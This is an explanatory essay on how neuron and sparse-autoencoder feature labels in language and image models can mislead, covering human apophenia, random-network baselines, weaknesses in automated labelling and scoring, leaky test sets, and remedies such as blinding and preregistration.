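Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often people see patterns. They had set out to find meaningful neurons in BERT, and a pilot with one dataset suggested that many neurons had clear meanings. In other datasets, the same neurons seemed to have different meanings. Neuron 221, for example, seemed to represent songs, dates or briefcases, depending on the dataset.

To find out how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and recorded 768 numbers from the last layer for each sentence, treating each of the 768 positions as a neuron. Readers then saw lists of ten sentences. Each list held the top-activating sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top-activating sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two people read each list, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not whether the list was random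 or top-activating.

| Source of the list | Lists | Both readers saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80 percent | 12 percent | 8 percent |
| Random directions | 33 | 82 percent | 0 | 18 percent |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 percent | 48 percent | 38 percent |

The patterns for random directions were also as strong as those for neurons. A pattern had to fit at least three of the ten sentences in a list. On average, patterns fitted 6.9 sentences for random directions, 6.8 for neurons and 5.05 for random sentences. With so few lists, though, the true gap between neurons and random directions could be about 20 points either way.

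The 14 percent for random sentences understates how often one person sees a pattern, because it requires two people to agree. Both readers saw a pattern in 4 of the 29 random lists, and exactly one reader did in another 11. The rate for a single reader is therefore

(4 + 11/2) / 29 ≈ 33 percent

A researcher who labels neurons without a partner, as many do, might see a pattern in a third of lists that were not chosen using any neuron. The rate also depends heavily on the reader. One reader recorded 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 lists.

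Some of the patterns readers found in random sentences were probably real, since every dataset has topics that come up often. Other patterns were loose enough to fit sentences with little in common. The readers' notes on the various lists include "nature", "quoted speech" and "very long sentences".

When Bolukbasi and colleagues grouped labels that meant the same thing, they still counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, rather than the one expected if each neuron had a single meaning.

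Neurons did about as well as random directions in BERT, but this may not hold for other kinds of neuron. In most layers that researchers label, an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to expect meanings to line up with neurons. The 768 numbers at the end of BERT do not come directly from such a function, so there was less reason to expect them to beat random directions. This may partly explain why the BERT result differs from the AlexNet one.

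### Where the patterns came from

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed is that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from with high accuracy. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the Quora questions furthest along a direction to resemble the sentences from novels furthest along it.

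That explains why the patterns change between datasets. To explain why patterns appear at all, the researchers pointed to local similarity. BERT places sentences with similar content close together, so the ten sentences furthest along a direction often come from the same neighbourhood. Similarly, the ten most north-easterly villages in a country may well share a dialect, but "north-east" doesn't mean that dialect.

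They tested this idea by comparing the distances among a list's top sentences with the distances between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours. The overlap between these two sets of distances, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for lists in which readers saw a meaning and 0.010 for the others. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are small, so it is hard to say how much of the illusion local similarity explains.

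The same unusual sentences also appear in many of the lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, made the top ten for 56 neurons. The most unusual 1 percent of Quora sentences filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. Someone who reads the lists for many neurons will keep seeing the same sentences and may mistake them for separate evidence. But leaving out the most unusual 1 or even 10 percent of sentences did not remove the illusion.

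The third cause is readers' tendency to see patterns that aren't there. The best measure of this tendency is how often they find patterns in the random sentences, though topics that are common in the datasets make that rate somewhat too high.

Some of BERT's neurons do track something in every dataset. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Chance would produce a steady trend for 2/5!, or 1.7 percent, of neuron-word pairs, but between 23 and 30 percent had one in each dataset. In all four datasets, 1.9 percent of pairs had steady trends, which would almost never happen by chance if the datasets were independent. Quotation marks, "can" and "is" had steady trends for the most neurons, though a person reading ten sentences would be unlikely to see "is" as their common theme.

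### What a pattern is worth

Bayes' rule turns these rates into the chance that a pattern reflects a neuron's meaning. Let M be the event that the neuron has one true meaning and S the event that a reader sees a pattern in its exemplars. Then

P(M | S) = P(S | M)P(M) / [P(S | M)P(M) + P(S | not M)P(not M)]

Suppose that 10 percent of neurons have one true meaning and that readers see a pattern in 90 percent of those. Out of 1,000 neurons, 100 have one meaning, and readers see a pattern in 90 of them. Readers also see false patterns in some of the other 900. If they do so 14 percent of the time, as with random sentences, they see 126 false patterns, and 90 of the 216 patterns they see are correct, or 42 percent. If they do so 82 percent of the time, as with random directions, they see 738 false patterns, and 90 of the 828 patterns they see are correct, or 11 percent.

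At the higher rate, reading the list barely changes the estimated chance that the neuron has a meaning, which was 10 percent beforehand.

The 10 and 90 percent in this calculation are invented, and only the false-pattern rates come from the BERT study. The calculation assumes that the neuron was drawn at random, not chosen as the cleanest of thousands, and that readers who see a pattern in a meaningful neuron always see the right one. If they sometimes label such a neuron "public transport" when it responds to delays, the true figures are lower.

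The answer also depends heavily on the share of neurons that have one meaning:

| Neurons with one true meaning | False-pattern rate 14 percent | 33 percent (one reader) | 82 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 42 percent right | 23 percent right | 11 percent right |
| 35 percent | 78 percent right | 59 percent right | 37 percent right |
| 70 percent | 94 percent right | 86 percent right | 72 percent right |

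A defender who believes that most neurons have clear meanings can therefore reasonably trust a quick label, but that trust comes almost entirely from the prior belief and very little from the coherence of the list. The false-pattern rates are also uncertain. Four lists out of 29 is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 31 percent. The 42 percent in the table would become about 65 percent at the low end of that range and 25 percent at the high end.

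### Random sentences or random directions

Random sentences are good for testing whether readers see patterns in unselected text. But they are too easy a comparison for a neuron's exemplars, because they lack the local similarity that gives the top sentences for almost any direction something in common.

The BERT results suggest that 14 percent is too low for neurons without a single meaning. With that rate and the assumptions above, readers would see patterns in about 22 percent of neurons, but they saw them in 80 percent. To reach 80 percent while keeping the 14 percent rate, about 87 percent of BERT's neurons would need to have a single meaning. That is hard to believe because the average neuron produced 2.5 patterns across four datasets.

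Random directions share the local similarity, so they are the fairer comparison for a claim that a neuron is special. But a random direction may carry some meaning of its own. It is very unlikely to closely match any given meaningful direction, because in 768 dimensions the cosine between the two is typically about 0.04, where 1 means they are the same. However, weak matches with many meaningful directions could influence which sentences rank highest, and some of the patterns readers saw may have been partly correct. In that case, 82 percent overstates the rate of false patterns. For BERT, the true rate is probably well above 14 percent and may be close to 82 percent.

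If readers find patterns in close to 82 percent of comparison lists, counting patterns is also of very little use for estimating how many neurons have a meaning. Readers would see patterns in 82 percent of neurons if none had a meaning and in 90 percent if all did, and a study with 25 lists is too small to distinguish those two cases.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing labels on several datasets, and the same arithmetic shows why that can help so much. In the example with random directions, there were 828 patterns. If a second dataset showed the same pattern for 90 percent of the neurons with a real meaning but only 10 percent of the others, 81 real meanings and about 74 false patterns would remain, so 52 percent would be right. A third dataset with the same rates would raise that to 91 percent. These rates are invented, and similar datasets would help less because they could repeat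 the same accidental patterns.

A label that holds on every dataset may still describe a pattern that the network passes on from its input rather than one it learned, so researchers also need to compare the network with untrained ones.

### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison for SAE features. They used the Pythia family of language models, which are transformers (the type of network behind most modern language models), with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

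- the normal, trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each set of trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random embedding every time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

The researchers drew 100 random features from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each feature and then, in the fuzzing test, judged marked tokens using only that label. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as model size increased.

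The control's low score shows that labels can fail the test. Labels worked on random networks because those networks still gave each word a consistent representation. Many features of the random networks seem to have responded to a single word or word fragment, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". A label that names the word will predict such a feature well.

Heap and colleagues explain how a random layer can preserve this information. Suppose that the input x is a mixture of a few active ingredients out of many, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and D holds the direction of each ingredient. Multiplying x by random weights W gives

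Wx = (WD)z

Only the directions of the ingredients z have changed, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications, and in small experiments some of these seemed to make the mixture even sparser. The researchers leave open whether random networks mainly preserve this structure or add to it.

One thing did separate trained models from random ones, which was how many different tokens a feature responds to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

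H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires on many words has a higher entropy. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

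Looking at features one by one revealed a difference that the average score had hidden. In random models, features that responded to many tokens tended to have labels that predicted them badly. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still had good labels.

The example lists also include a case of apophenia in which the reader was a language model. One feature from a fully random network fired on "Stark" in Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The model labeled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, although the pattern in the examples is the string "Stark".

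The usual objection is that single-word features make the test too easy. When the first version of the paper came out, a commenter in the discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* noted that all three sampled features in the random case were single-word features. The commenter gave an example of a feature that tracks position in the text and doubted that an SAE trained on a random transformer would contain one. Another participant expected features from random networks to be much worse than those from real language models.

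Earlier evidence supported this view. Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, cited in the same discussion, included a version with random weights. The researchers found many single-token features there, including "span" and "file", but could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides. In chess models, too, SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from board games because a concept like "serendipitous" is rare in text, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be.

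These objections are good evidence that SAEs find things in trained networks that random networks lack, which Heap and colleagues do not deny. But they don't show that we can infer learned features from a high average score. For a single feature, the comparison with a random network matters most when the label is simple, like "fires on the word 'papers'". A label that covers many different words and predicts the feature well is much harder to get from a random network.

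### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder weights wᵢ determine which texts activate feature i, and dᵢ is the feature's direction. The researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the directions dᵢ stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the encoder weights wᵢ stayed at their random starting values, and the SAE could learn only each feature's threshold and direction. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

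The researchers trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, mainly using one layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, and drew 200 random features. GPT-4o-mini labelled each feature from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly, then used the label to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half of the 100 did, so guessing would score 0.50. The paper reports main scores of 0.87 for the restricted SAEs and 0.90 for ordinary ones.

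The same SAEs also took tests that involve no labels:

| SAE | Variation in activations reproduced | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results as showing that the restricted SAEs match the ordinary ones, but no single restricted SAE did so on every test. Their summary compares the ordinary SAE with the best restricted version for each test (random directions for predicting concepts, soft-frozen directions for editing facts), which is a mild form of cherry-picking. Across two models and several layers, ordinary SAEs were significantly better at reproducing activations in all 30 comparisons, at predicting concepts in 21 and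 at editing facts in 20. The labelling scores come from a single run, so there is no similar check on the gap between 0.87 and 0.90.

Still, some of the restricted versions did strikingly well. The concept-prediction test helps explain why. The researchers use the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and they conclude that even a random dictionary has many chances to contain one that works.

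The soft-frozen SAE had more freedom than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of its allowed directions including any given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction doesn't have to match a feature exactly to be useful. If r is the random starting direction and t is a target at right angles to it, then

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

satisfies the restriction and has a cosine of 0.6 with the target. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore learn a good deal about each target. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves room for a cosine of about 0.31, and the SAE with that limit did somewhat worse, scoring 0.64 for predicting concepts and 0.68 for editing facts.

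The soft-frozen SAE and the one with random directions also had freely trained encoders, so training determined which texts activated their features, and the labelling model read those texts. Good labels for these features show that a high score is poor evidence that the network uses the direction dᵢ, but they don't show that people find patterns in random lists.

The SAE with a random encoder is much closer to the comparison Szegedy's group made, because its top texts are those for random directions. Only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7, while the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues rightly stress that some of these features have abstract labels, which is a useful warning. But the BERT readers saw patterns in 82 percent of lists from random directions. The models, readers and standards differ, so the two figures are only loosely comparable, but they fit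 what happened in AlexNet, where a rotated direction could have consistent top images and still do worse across the whole dataset. Both results suggest that random directions are easier to tell apart from meaningful units when a label has to predict activations on new inputs than when it only has to fit the exemplars.

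## Whether labelling by language models removes the bias

Someone who labels neurons by hand chooses which neuron to read, then usually judges alone whether the label fits. A language model can be used for both steps. In 2023 OpenAI used one to label and score every neuron in GPT-2, so nobody had to pick the promising ones. The scores were based on predictions that could turn out wrong. Defenders and sceptics of published labels disagree about whether this removes the bias or only automates it.

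### The case for automation

Language models can label far more units than people can. Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce labelled all 458,752 neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $21,000. A human expert labelled 100 of them at about 3.6 minutes each. At that speed, one person would need about 14 years of full-time work to label the whole model. SAE features can be even cheaper to label. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million of them, without scoring the labels, at $200.

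Labelling every neuron also reveals the failures. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its labels scored poorly, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Other researchers can also use a complete set of labels and scores to calculate averages or draw their own random samples.

The labelling model isn't told which units the researchers hope to find. That removes one source of confirmation bias, but people show the bias even when they have no stake in the answer, and a language model may show a similar one. Heap and colleagues' example of "Stark", which a model labelled as a word for people with authority, suggests that apophenia can also occur in automated labelling. The case for automation therefore depends mainly on the scores, which are supposed to catch bad labels.

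### Explain, then simulate

The method that Steven Bills and colleagues developed at OpenAI has four steps:

1. Run tens of thousands of short texts through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts, with each token's activation rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and ask for a short label.
3. Give the label to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, together with texts that have no activations on them. For each token t, the simulator assigns a probability pₜ(k) to each level k from 0 to 10. The simulated activation is the average level, sₜ = Σ k·pₜ(k).
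4. Compare the simulated activations with the real ones.

The comparison uses the ordinary correlation coefficient over all the tokens together:

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²]

Here aₜ is the real activation on token t, and ā and s̄ are the two averages. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the neuron scores about 0.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "She missed the tram" are 0, 0, 0 and 8. The simulator, given the label "late public transport", predicts 0, 4, 0 and 8, which includes some response to "missed". The score is 0.87. Halving all four predictions would not change it, because correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of scale.

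The choice of texts for the third step greatly affects the score. Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random texts might not activate a neuron at all. OpenAI therefore often used a "top-and-random" set, with five of the texts that activate the neuron most and five random ones. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university class notes on the method, gives an average score of 0.147 on these sets for neurons in the network's tenth layer.

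OpenAI also had a harder test, which put the simulated activations into GPT-2 in place of the real ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average)

A label passes this test only if it captures what affects the rest of the network. The test takes a lot of compute, and the team found that correlation was a reasonable substitute, so they mostly used correlation.

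### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is inactive on almost all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a good label should first of all separate the texts that activate the feature from those that don't. In both of their tests, a language model answers yes or no, about a whole text in detection and about the marked tokens in fuzzing. Researchers often report the result as balanced accuracy:

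balanced accuracy = ½ [P(yes | active) + P(no | inactive)]

Random guessing scores 0.5. Both tests take much less compute than simulation because they require only a short answer for each text instead of a number for each token.

The two tests catch different mistakes. For example, a feature might fire on "for" only in phrases about waiting, but be labelled "the word 'for'". This label would score well on fuzzing, because the marked word in the active texts is always "for" and the random marks in the inactive texts mostly fall on other words. Detection would expose the error, because many inactive texts also contain "for". Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests for this reason.

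Both tests can miss a feature whose meaning lies in its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation but has a detection score of only 0.6. They therefore added a test that scores a label by how well it describes the text a model produces when researchers strengthen the feature.

### Labels that are too broad

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's highest-scoring labels, which should be the most reliable. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. They reviewed these sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent valid. They also searched a large body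 of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

The neurons fired on 64 percent of the words that fitted their labels, and the labels fitted 50 percent of the words that activated the neurons. In Klayman and Ha's terms, the labels had a false-positive rate of 36 percent and a miss rate of 50 percent. These neurons were roughly the best half a percent of all those OpenAI labelled.

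A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired during a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, labelled "years, specifically four-digit years", fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

The labels were informative. When Huang and colleagues paired neurons with labels at random, the combined measure of both error rates fell from 0.56 to 0. Their standard was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had claimed only that these labels explained most of the strongest activations. Some of the misses may be weak activations that the labels were never meant to cover. But a reader who sees "days of the week" beside a score above 0.8 will probably expect the neuron to fire on every day of the week, including Thursday.

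Among the 300 labels, a higher OpenAI score did not go with fewer errors (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range, so the score may still be useful across its whole range. But it is a poor way to rank labels that score this high.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network used the neurons as their labels suggested. GPT-2 can correctly complete "The year after 2023 is", for example. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has when the prompt contains a different year should change the answer. They found little or no such effect.

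#### Why the scores missed the errors

Huang and colleagues explain the high scores with the example of a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000" and fit the label. Only a text containing "2001" could reveal the mistake, and it would have to be among the five random texts.

The same thing happens to the neuron that fires on 1 text in 1,000 and has the label "public transport", which fits 1 text in 100. About 0.9 percent of all texts fit this label without activating the neuron. The chance that five random texts include at least one of them is

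1 − (1 − 0.009)⁵ ≈ 4.4 percent

So about 96% of the time, the scoring set contains no example that could show the label is too broad. Automating the test and running it on 300,000 neurons doesn't fix this, because the scoring sets would still rarely include such an example.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, studied the problem for 18 different measures of how well a label fits. They give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

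| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label (recall) | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron (precision) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that fires on pets, the label "animal" has the same recall as "pet", and "dog" has the same precision. Overlap, the measure that Zhou, Bau and colleagues used on AlexNet, is highest for "pet", the correct label.

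Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general checks. They started from a correct label and the list of inputs that fit it. In the missing labels test, they removed a random half of those inputs, as if the label had become too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the list with random inputs, as if it had become too broad. Any sensible measure should give the damaged label a lower score. They repeated this for units in image and language models and counted how often the score fell noticeably:

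| Measure | Missing labels: score fell (percent of units) | Extra labels: score fell (percent of units) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |
| Correlation, evenly sampled inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Overlap | 93.6 | 99.8 |

Only five of the 18 measures passed both checks reliably. Recall, which may be the most common way to check a label, failed the second check completely. A researcher who shows people a neuron's exemplars and asks whether the label describes them is measuring only recall. Like Wason's students, the researcher is using a positive test strategy, checking only inputs that activate the neuron.

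Correlation is a good measure on evenly sampled inputs, but not on top-and-random samples. When half the inputs are ones that activate the unit strongly, correlation behaves more like recall, which is how Oikarinen and colleagues explain Huang's findings. They also tested the measures on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. On a scale where 1 means every correct label outranked every wrong one, correlation scored 0.88 with even sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, while recall scored 0.67.

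Detection and fuzzing have the same problem. Paulo and colleagues point out that detection includes inactive texts and so measures precision as well as recall. But when half the test texts are active and the inactive ones are random, precision is much higher than it would be in ordinary text. The "public transport" label would get a balanced accuracy above 99 percent, and about 99 percent of the test texts that fit it would activate the neuron, compared with only 10 percent of the texts that fit it in ordinary text.

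Some automated methods test a label only on texts written to fit it. This can reveal that the label "animal" is too broad, but not that "dog" is too narrow. Huang and colleagues avoided this weakness by also starting from the neuron's own activations.

OpenAI's team had also noticed that labels were too broad. They raised the labels' scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples, then showing it the neuron's activations on them and asking it to revise the label. This is close to what Wason's successful students did, and it probably improves a label more than another ten exemplars would.

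### Choosing the best labels and the best units

Even when a pipeline covers every unit, researchers can select which labels to keep. Choi and colleagues generated 25 candidate labels for each neuron, scored each one and published the best. For one neuron, which responds to fragments such as "ab" and "stab", the five printed candidates averaged 0.25, while the best one scored 0.86.

Selecting a label this way is much better than picking the one that feels right. The scores come from texts the labelling model had not seen, and Choi and colleagues describe the procedure openly. The best of 25 labels may still score highest partly by luck on those texts. Choi and colleagues checked for this by scoring the winning labels for 100 random neurons on a third set of texts, and the average changed by only 0.04.

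That check guards against a label winning by luck, but not against a label that is too broad. The winner was chosen using 20 texts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones, so an overly broad label could fail on an even smaller share of the texts than in OpenAI's set. Adding candidates won't help if the test can't distinguish "public transport" from the right answer. Choi and colleagues report "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and conclude that labelling needs a score based on precision.

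A label's score also depends on which model simulates the neuron. With a simulator that Choi and colleagues trained themselves, their automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the human expert's averaged 0.55. With an ordinary model following OpenAI's instructions, the same two sets averaged 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic labels scored higher both times, but each was the best of 25 attempts, while the expert made about three attempts per neuron and could revise a label after seeing its score. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator might learn links between labels and activations that make no sense to people. If so, keeping the best of 25 would favour labels that score well because of those links.

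OpenAI tried selecting the unit as well as the label. The team started with random directions in the tenth layer, then repeatedly wrote a label for each direction and adjusted the direction to fit the label better. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score reached 0.718, higher than about 98.5 percent of the neurons. These directions may be more meaningful than neurons, as the theory of superposition would suggest. But a search for high-scoring directions will find some whether or not the network uses them, so the score alone can't show whether it does.

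#### The ten best on another draw

A researcher with a million scored units will naturally want to show the best ten. Although no person judged these units to be clear, they are free of the bias that spoils a hand-picked gallery only if the same units would score highest when scored again.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this with SAEs for two language models, using about 250 active features in each experiment. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the labels, or the wording of a label whose meaning stayed the same. They then measured how consistent each feature's score was:

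consistency = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A value near 1 means that the scores mostly reflect lasting differences between features. Near 0, they mostly reflect the change in the pipeline. (Estimates can come out slightly negative.) For the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the results were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
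| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model writing the labels | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Simulation and detection scores changed little when a label was reworded, but they changed almost completely when the pipeline drew different examples for the same features. Fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout, and even rewording a label could change them considerably. Results for the larger model were much the same.

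For simulation and detection, the top ten features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Two random sets of ten from 250 features share 0.4 features on average, and share none about two times in three.

The consistency figures also give a rough idea of what would happen to a showcase on a second draw. If scores behave in the usual way for noisy measurements,

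expected new score = average + consistency × (old score − average)

Suppose the average detection score is 0.67 and a feature in the showcase has 0.95. With a consistency of 0.18, its expected score on the next draw of examples is about 0.72. The feature got into the showcase mostly through luck with the examples, just as luck with the first ten examples can fill a gallery with poor labels. Automation makes this worse in one way, by giving the researcher many more units to choose from.

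The mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. Automated scores can therefore be informative about a large random sample of units even when they provide very little information about any one of them.

Averages are harder to compare between papers. Van der Ben and colleagues found that pipeline choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, for every score and both models. In simulation scores for Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the SAE's design for less than 7 percent. A team that wants its SAE to look better than last year's could probably achieve this by changing the texts, even without intending to mislead.

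Some of this instability may be specific to the experiment. Each collection held 320,000 tokens (10,000 texts of 32 tokens each), while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. A rare feature therefore has few examples, and they may not represent it well. A feature may also score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code because it behaves differently there. But scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text, where that explanation is less convincing. The study measured only whether scores are repeatable, and labels that are too broad could still score well even if scores were perfectly repeatable.

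### Scoring a label without reading it

A high score is supposed to mean that the label helped the model predict the unit's behaviour. Chen (2026) shows in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that a high score on some widely used test sets doesn't establish this, because the way a pipeline builds its test items can give away the answer.

The clearest case comes from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels and scores for SAE features. In its older fuzzing tests for a small GPT-2 model, each text is 17 tokens long, and the pipeline cuts the active ones so that the strongest activation usually falls in the middle, on the ninth token. Here are two invented items for a feature labelled "public transport", counting each word as one token and with the marked words in bold:

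- We stood on the quay because the last **ferry** had gone and nobody knew when another would
- My **sister** keeps her **paints** in a tin under the stairs **and** only opens it **on** Sundays

The scoring model has to decide whether the marked words fit the label. "Ferry" fits, and the four words in the second item don't. But the model could get both items right without knowing the label, by answering yes whenever the ninth word is marked.

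Chen applied this rule to the stored tests of 500 random features. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. A rule that only counted the marks reached 0.969. According to *eleuther_fuzz*, Neuronpedia's short description of the test, inactive texts get random marks in the same proportion as active ones. But in the marks Chen reconstructed, active texts had 1.9 on average and inactive ones 3.6. The code marks only the stronger activations in an active text, but it also counts the weak ones when it sets the number of marks for an inactive text.

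The main weakness of the 0.979 figure is that it relies on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code was used. If the marks in the inactive texts fell at random positions, the ninth-word rule would score 0.880 on average and would not beat the models on significantly more of the tests. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions, so it avoids most of this uncertainty.

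Changing the length of the texts did not solve the problem. In 27 newer tests on a Gemma model, the texts are 127 tokens long and the strongest activation can fall anywhere. The equivalent of the ninth-word rule, which checks the middle token, dropped to 0.552, close to chance. But counting marks scored 0.981, while the language models scored 0.794. In the current version of the open-source code from Paulo's team, Chen found another fixed position that reveals the answer. The labelling model had also already seen ten of the 50 test texts for each feature.

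OpenAI's simulation data contain a different cue, because the published files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. GPT-4 never saw this order, so it could not have used the cue. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted an activation of 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every token in the rest. This scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Knowing only which texts are active, and not which words in them matter, was therefore enough to score higher than GPT-4 did with the label.

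#### Whether the models used the cues

The rule's higher score doesn't show that the scoring models followed it. If they had only checked whether the ninth word was marked, they would have scored higher than 0.838. Chen examined the few items where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer. On 11 active texts with no mark in the middle, each of three models answered correctly nine or ten times, and all three correctly rejected the five inactive texts that had a middle mark. Sixteen items per model is a very small sample, but the models showed no sign of using the shortcut on them. They tended to do better on features where counting marks worked well, so they may have used the number of marks to some extent.

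There is also good evidence that some models use the labels. Chen cut longer texts at random points, so that a feature's strongest activation could fall anywhere, and compared simulations from each feature's own label with simulations from other features' labels. Across 49 features, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with the wrong ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The best rule based on a single position, chosen after seeing the results, scored only 0.015.

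Jev's rankings of the features on the stored and new texts were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.732, and a preregistered test did not show that the cue had changed the order. But Jev's average fell from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on the new ones, though the new texts also differed in length and in how many were inactive.

The risk is probably greater for models trained on such data. Chen trained a small model on the stored texts of 360 features to predict, from a feature's label, which tokens would activate it. The model scored 0.526 on 100 other features. An identical model that was given no labels scored 0.438, or 83 percent of that. Simulators like the one Choi and colleagues trained may not have this fault, since their texts and training were different, but swapping the labels would be an easy way to check.

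However, a label can beat a swapped label even if it is much too broad. For example, "public transport" would easily do so for a neuron that activates on only one in ten texts about public transport, because the swapped label will usually be about something unrelated. Chen's new sets had five random texts for each feature, as OpenAI's did, so they would seldom include a text that could show that the label is too broad.

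## Random sampling, blinding and preregistration

Psychologists, doctors and neuroscientists have long had routines for limiting cherry-picking and confirmation bias, and people who label neurons can borrow them. Each routine works against a particular error and leaves others as they were:

| Remedy | What it counters | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of units | Showing only the clean ones | Readers can still see patterns that aren't there |
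| Blinding | Ratings that lean towards the result a rater hopes for | A blinded rater can still misread every list |
| Decoy lists | Ignorance of how often raters find false patterns | Nobody learns which labels are false |
| Held-out examples | Testing a label on the examples that suggested it | Labels that are too broad can pass if the test has no near misses |
| Preregistration | Changing the question or the pass mark after seeing the results | The measure may be a poor one |

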